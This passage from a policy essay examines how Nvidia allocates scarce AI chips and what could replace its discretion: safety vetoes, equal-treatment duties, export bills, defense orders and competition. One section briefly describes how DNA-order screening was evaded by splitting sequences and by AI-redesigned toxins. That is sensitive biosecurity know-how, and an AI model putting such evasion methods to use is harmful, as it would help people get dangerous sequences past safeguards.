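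Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires labs to stop when their models become too dangerous, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The same reasoning would protect chip sellers if a law required them to see a certificate. Without such a law, Nvidia can apply a test alone with little legal risk, but labs can buy elsewhere. If all the sellers applied one together, labs couldn't easily avoid it, but the sellers might have to defend it in court for years. Felstead similarly notes that the commitments and penalties that make a joint pause by labs work also prove that the labs have an agreement.

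### A veto that others would want

If Nvidia could stop a lab for safety reasons, other people would want to use that power for their own purposes. A president who disliked a lab's chief executive would have a reason to call Huang, who would be inclined to listen because Nvidia needs export licenses and faces several federal investigations. The White House has already been in touch with Nvidia's directors about who should run the company.

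Governments have used companies to put pressure on others before. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the head of New York's financial regulator urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. According to the group, she also privately told one insurer that she would overlook its other violations if it cut those ties. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the group's right to free speech. The group could sue because it had learned enough about the conversations to describe them. But a lab whose GPUs arrived three months late might never find out that an official had asked for the delay.

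The US government can already act against a lab directly. In June 2026 it pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A veto over chips could still add to the government's power, because pressure through a supplier is easier to deny and therefore more tempting to officials. When the government pulls a model off the market, everyone can see that it is gone, and the lab can challenge the order in court.

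Nvidia could also be tempted to use the veto for its own gain. To apply a safety test, it would have to learn about labs' plans and failures, and that information would be valuable to it because it invests in some labs and develops its own models. The forum post *Nvidia doesn't just sell shovels* warns that writers on AI governance treat Nvidia as a passive supplier, when it might one day try to lead the race itself. The post offers little evidence and considers the most extreme version of this scenario unlikely. It also acknowledges that the big labs are developing their own chips, which would weaken Nvidia's hold over them.

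Nvidia's defenders could reply that it already has this power, and that a written safety policy would at least give people a standard to hold it to. That is a fair argument for rules about how Nvidia uses its power, but a safety role would also give it an excuse for refusals that it now has to explain as shortages or data center delays. People would find it hard to argue with a company that said it was preventing a catastrophe and couldn't share the details. This objection is the hardest to answer while Nvidia makes the decision, because it applies even if Nvidia is competent and means well.

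### How DNA companies screen their customers

Companies that make DNA to order have screened customers for years without a dominant seller in charge. A biologist can email them a genetic sequence and receive the DNA within days or weeks, and a terrorist could order pieces of a deadly virus the same way. In 2009 several of the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members say they have about 80% of the world's capacity. No law required it, but they agreed to verify every customer, compare every ordered sequence with a database of dangerous organisms, and have an expert review any match.

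Companies that sell synthetic DNA have advantages that a chip seller lacks. Their customers send them the sequence, so they can examine the thing that might be dangerous. Governments had already published lists of the worst viruses and toxins, so the companies didn't have to decide for themselves what to screen for. Few orders match anything on the lists, so a company loses little business by being careful. A chip order gives the seller nothing comparable to examine, and experts still disagree about which AI abilities are too dangerous.

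Even with those advantages, screening has failed badly in tests. With the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. They used fairly simple tricks, such as splitting the sequence and attaching harmless DNA to the pieces. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. The team helped the software's makers fix most of the problem before publishing the details.

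Sellers can share a safety standard without any one of them having a veto, as the DNA companies do. A customer wrongly refused by one company can try another, which protects honest scientists far better than an appeal to a single supplier would. But a dishonest customer can also try another company, and the MIT researchers needed only one supplier to make a mistake.

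## What rules or institutions could replace the seller's discretion?

The DNA companies agreed on a standard, but each still decides whom to supply. Nvidia's customers might want more protection, such as a rule Nvidia can't change on its own and someone outside Nvidia to complain to. A government could supervise Nvidia's choices, give some buyers priority by law, or allocate the chips itself. It could also encourage competition until no single seller's choice matters much.

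| Alternative | Who decides | Published standard | Appeal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to treat customers alike | Nvidia, under a regulator | A formula for sharing scarce chips | To the regulator | Weeks, if the regulator can act before chips ship |
| American buyers first | Nvidia or the Commerce Department, under a law | Where the buyer is based | Usually none for a buyer | Weeks per sale |
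| Defense priority orders | The president and federal agencies | National defense needs | The seller can ask for relief | Days or weeks |
| Public computers | A research agency | The merit of each project | Often just a new application | Months to apply, years to build |
| Export licenses | The Commerce Department | Published conditions, plus judgment | For the exporter only | Months |
| More competition | Each seller | None required | Buying elsewhere | Years, until rivals have chips to spare |

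### A duty to treat customers alike

Common carriers, such as railroads and telephone companies, have long had to serve anyone who pays a reasonable price and to treat similar customers alike. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) would apply similar rules to the companies that supply AI developers. They argue that antitrust cases come too late and deal with one company's conduct at a time, while a duty set in advance can prevent the harm. In Equitable Growth's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, Narechania specifically includes equal terms for access to hardware.

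Narechania and Sitaraman reject the common complaint that AI changes too fast to regulate, because the same few companies keep supplying the chips and cloud computing even as new models constantly appear. This is a good argument for a permanent duty but a weaker one for rules about shortages, since this shortage could end before Congress passed a law and an agency worked out the details.

American railroads had a problem much like Nvidia's in the early 1900s, when coal mines often wanted more cars than the railroads had. The railroads rated each mine by how much coal it could produce and shared out the cars in proportion. But the Illinois Central left some cars out of the count, including those that carried coal for its own engines, so some mines got cars beyond their share. The federal railroad regulator ordered it to count them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. A regulator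 checking Nvidia's allocations would similarly have to ask whether chips promised in a financing deal counted toward a customer's share.

### Three buyers and 75,000 chips

Suppose Nvidia has 75,000 GPUs to sell this quarter. An established lab orders 100,000, a neocloud orders 40,000 and a startup orders 10,000, so the orders add up to twice the supply. A law that required "equal treatment" could mean any of these:

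| Rule | Lab | Neocloud | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to orders | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| First come, first served, if the lab orders first | 75,000 | 0 | 0 |
| First come, first served, if the lab orders last | 25,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| A reserved 10,000 each, then in proportion | 43,750 | 21,250 | 10,000 |
| Equal shares, up to each buyer's order | 32,500 | 32,500 | 10,000 |

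With a reserved minimum, Nvidia first allocates 10,000 GPUs to each buyer, 30,000 in total. The remaining 45,000 cover 37.5% of the 120,000 still on order.

The startup would gain the most from that rule. If it trained only on these GPUs, the reserve would shorten a run of 10²⁶ operations from 257 days with 5,000 Blackwells to 129 days with 10,000. The reserve would also take 6,250 GPUs from the lab, whose run of 10²⁷ operations would then take 294 days instead of 257. A regulator would have to decide whether helping new competitors justifies that 37-day delay.

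A worse problem with sharing in proportion to orders is that it rewards exaggeration. If the neocloud asks for 80,000 GPUs instead of 40,000, total orders rise to 190,000 and everyone gets 39.5% of what they asked for. The neocloud's share rises from 20,000 to about 31,600, while the lab gets 39,500 and the startup 3,900. The others will soon learn to do the same. If all three triple their true orders, each gets the same number of GPUs as if all had ordered honestly, but Nvidia now sees demand for 450,000 GPUs and may promise its suppliers far too much money.

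Under first come, first served, a late buyer gains nothing by exaggerating. But buyers have a reason to order as early as possible, which favors companies rich enough to commit years ahead. Under a reserved minimum, the lab could divide its order among ten companies, each asking for 10,000 GPUs. With the neocloud and the startup, 12 buyers would then claim 120,000 reserved GPUs when only 75,000 exist. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to trace who owned each buyer, as banks do.

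Equal shares remove the reason to exaggerate, since the neocloud gets 32,500 chips whether it asks for 40,000 or 80,000. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that no other rule treats buyers alike, wastes nothing and gives nobody a reason to misstate their needs, as long as each buyer wants to get as close as possible to the amount it needs. But the lab could still cheat by splitting itself into several buyers. It could also fairly object that it serves far more people than the neocloud.

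A regulator could instead keep proportional shares but count each buyer's order only up to the number of GPUs that its data centers have the electricity to run. Forty thousand Blackwells with their servers and networking draw about 84 megawatts, so a neocloud with an 84-megawatt connection couldn't claim 80,000. The railroads' ratings of coal mines worked in much the same way. As Kirkwood notes, Nvidia already favors customers it expects to use chips quickly, but a published limit would let outsiders check its decisions. The limit would still favor companies that already have buildings and power.

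### Published rules and an outside auditor

Nvidia could replace much of its discretion with rules even without a law. It could publish how it ranks customers in the queue, how late a data center must be to lose its place, and who may approve an exception. An outside auditor could check the order records against those rules and report how many deliveries Nvidia moved and why, without naming the customers.

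But an auditor that Nvidia chose and paid might be reluctant to criticize it, and couldn't order it to change a decision. Britain gave a public official that kind of power over supermarkets when suppliers complained about them. Many suppliers were afraid to object to bad treatment because a large chain could drop their products, much as a neocloud might fear that Nvidia would deliver its chips late if it complained. Since 2013 a Groceries Code Adjudicator has enforced a published code on the biggest chains. Suppliers can complain in confidence, and the adjudicator can settle disputes, investigate and impose fines.

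In 2016 the first adjudicator, Christine Tacon, found that Tesco had seriously broken the code by delaying payments to suppliers. Her investigation took about a year. A chip adjudicator would need to act faster, perhaps by ordering Nvidia to hold the disputed GPUs for a few weeks. Complaints would also be harder to keep confidential. A supermarket has thousands of suppliers, but Nvidia could easily guess which neocloud had complained about 8,000 late B300s.

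### Separating supply from investment

Some railroads owned coal mines, so they had a reason to send cars to those mines first. In 1906 Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods that they had produced or had an interest in. The Supreme Court weakened the ban three years later by ruling that owning shares in a mining company didn't count as an interest in its coal. Railroads could therefore keep their mines by putting them in separate companies.

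A law separating Nvidia's chip sales from its investments would have to cover shares, loans and lease guarantees, or Nvidia could get around it. Narechania and Sitaraman propose this kind of separation as one remedy, and the French competition authority has raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Full separation might force Nvidia to sell the $101 billion of shares that Tunguz counted. Some neoclouds would probably never have opened without Nvidia's help, and if they failed, the hyperscalers would own even more of the world's compute. Congress could instead let Nvidia keep its investments but stop the people who manage them from seeing or changing delivery dates. That would protect a neocloud already waiting for chips, but it wouldn't help one that never finished its data center because Nvidia wouldn't guarantee its lease.

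### American buyers first

Congress has come closest to regulating Nvidia's queue with the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed it in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. They objected in its text (Congressional Record, 2025) that Americans were waiting many months for chips while American companies sold chips to countries under arms embargoes.

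Suppose Nvidia agreed to sell 20,000 chips to a Chinese company. The act would have required Nvidia to post the price and quantity where American buyers could see them, and give those buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips at the same price. If a startup asked for 3,000 and a university for 200, Nvidia would have had to put both ahead of the Chinese company. It would also have had to certify that no Americans were still waiting for the same or a comparable chip, that it expected the sale to cause no such backlog, and that foreign buyers weren't getting better terms. Without that certification, the Commerce Department would have had to deny the export license.

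During a shortage, the backlog condition alone could have stopped most sales to China. The act did much less to make allocation fair among American buyers. If the lab, the neocloud and the startup all asked for the same 75,000 chips, the act left the Commerce Department to write procedures for choosing among them.

Nvidia thought the GAIN AI Act was unnecessary. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," a spokesperson said, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* The public notices would have tested that claim, since few American customers would have asked for the chips if Nvidia was right.

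Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objects that, under the act, foreign buyers would negotiate knowing they could lose any deal at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* adds that the act covered even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Both effects would hurt Nvidia, but that would hardly trouble the act's supporters. MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, explains that the bill came just as the administration was loosening its controls on sales to China.

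The Senate passed GAIN in October 2025 in a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The law firm Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's lead AI adviser, had already urged senators to remove it. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, and the final defense bill left it out.

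Its successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced in April 2026, relies on officials instead of buyers. Before licensing a sale of less advanced AI chips to China, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sale wouldn't undermine American supply or divert factory capacity, according to Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress would get 30 days' notice, and the most capable chips would stay off limits for at least 18 months. Unlike GAIN, the act wouldn't give startups the right to see a pending sale and claim some of the chips.

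The new bill is more likely to pass. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and related bills on the day of Jensen Huang's hearing. By December 9 it was in the House's final version of the defense bill, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

### Defense orders and public computers

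The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a more direct way to reorder the queue. A federal agency can mark a contract as a "rated order", which the seller must fill before its ordinary ones. The seller normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept it, and can refuse only for limited reasons. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for 15,000 of the 75,000 GPUs in the example, the other buyers would share the remaining 60,000. They would get 40,000, 16,000 and 4,000, in proportion to their orders.

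Presidents have also used the act to protect a private customer. In January 2001, gas companies threatened to stop supplying Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy. President Clinton ordered them to keep delivering, and President Bush extended the order until early February. No court or regulator could easily have acted that fast.

The act is less suited to helping startups. Orders have to serve national defense. The president can control how a product is shared among civilian buyers only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. A president could still describe a favored lab's order as a defense need, and courts tend to defer to presidents on such questions. The act also can't make TSMC's factories in Taiwan produce more chips, so it mostly changes which buyers have to wait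 for them.

Public computers would give researchers another source of computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a "public option", a government service that competes with private ones and gives everyone a basic level of access. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips whose processors are similar to H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, they would need about 18 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations and almost 15 years for one of 10²⁷. Isambard-AI therefore has plenty of capacity for testing models or studying how they work, but far too little to compete with OpenAI.

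Isambard's designers also bought from Nvidia, so those building a public computer may have to wait for chips in the same queue as everyone else. Once it is running, officials rather than Nvidia decide who gets to use it. They can publish how they judge proposals, but a researcher may wait months for an answer, and a startup with a commercial product may not qualify.

Small buyers could also order through cooperatives, the user-owned companies that Narechania and Sitaraman recommend. Ten startups that each wanted 10,000 GPUs could place a single order for 100,000, as large as the established lab's. They would then have to agree on how to share the chips they received.

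### When the government decides

Sales of the H200 to China show what can happen when officials decide and Nvidia carries out the decision. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on January 15, ended the presumption that the government would deny these licenses. Officials now consider each application if Nvidia certifies that it meets several conditions:

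- The exports won't delay any existing or new order from an American customer for its advanced chips, allowing for normal waiting times.
- They won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The Chinese buyer checks its own customers and keeps unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.
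- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

If Americans had received 400,000 H200s, for example, China could get up to 200,000. An official can check that limit with simple arithmetic, but the promise about delays is much harder to verify. If American customers usually wait a year, a year's wait might count as "normal", so Nvidia could sign the certificate during a severe shortage. A startup that thought the certificate was false could complain to BIS, but the rule gives it no right to an answer.

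The public also had no chance to comment before the rule took effect. According to the Republican majority's summary for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Chinese buyers did get to edit draft security conditions for the sales, and they asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries that press reports had described as possible smuggling fronts. The analyst Chris McGuire, whose criticism Lawfare describes, thinks none of the rule's safeguards will keep the chips from China's military and that the government should ban all AI chip exports to China.

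The government also takes 25% of the proceeds through a tariff it collects when the chips enter the United States for required testing. If an American and a Chinese customer each offered $30,000 for an H200, the government would collect $7,500 from the Chinese sale and no such tariff if the chip went to an American data center. That gives the licensing authority a financial reason to approve exports, although $10 billion of sales would bring in only $2.5 billion, a very small part of the federal budget.

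According to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026), Huang testified that someone from the White House asked Nvidia in October 2025 for $25 million toward Donald Trump's new ballroom, while the company was waiting for Trump's decision on China. Nvidia paid and asked not to be named. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called the donation a possible "pay-to-play scheme" and asked Nvidia who had arranged it, according to The Straits Times' *US senator blasts Nvidia donation for Trump ballroom as ‘pay-to-play scheme’* (2026).

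The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia bought the decision. Public filings show no agreement linking the two, according to YAC News' *Trump approved Nvidia China chip sales after intelligence warning* (2026). The article also reports that Trump's accounts bought Nvidia shares around the time of the approval. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and many other companies gave to the ballroom too. The administration had agreed in August 2025 to let Nvidia sell the weaker H20 to China for a 15% share, so its policy was moving this way before the request.

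Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 sales, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS, 2026). Huang told the Senate that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

If Nvidia did win special treatment, moving the decision to the government only changed whom a company had to please. The licensing system still has some advantages over Nvidia's queue. Anyone can read its conditions and point out the loophole about waiting times, and the public knows about the White House's request because Congress could question Huang under oath. But a similar system for American labs would let officials with this much discretion decide who could train a frontier model. It would need stricter standards than the H200 rule and an appeals process for waiting labs.

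### What more competition would change

A customer that can buy equally good chips from another company doesn't need a regulator to protect it from Nvidia. Rivals can't yet replace a large Nvidia order quickly, but governments could help them grow by buying their chips. The US Energy Department's Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers, for example, use AMD's chips.

Rules that make software work on different companies' chips would also help, because Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, is one reason it is hard to leave Nvidia. More customers could then bargain with Nvidia as OpenAI has, without leaving.

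Adding more sellers wouldn't necessarily make allocation more neutral. Google and Amazon develop AI models themselves, so they have at least as much reason as Nvidia to favor some labs over others. A duty to treat customers alike might have to cover them too.

Competition also makes it harder for any one seller to enforce a safety test. Suppose each chip seller correctly turns away a dangerous buyer 90% of the time. With one seller, the buyer has a 10% chance of getting chips. With five sellers that decide independently, the chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Competition helps honest buyers too. If each seller wrongly refuses one honest buyer in ten, all five would refuse only about one in 100,000. In practice, sellers would tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller.

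If a law made all five sellers ask buyers for the same safety certificate, inspectors would have to watch five companies instead of one. They might also find more cheating, because a seller that ignored a missing certificate could take a multibillion-dollar order away from a competitor that obeyed the law.
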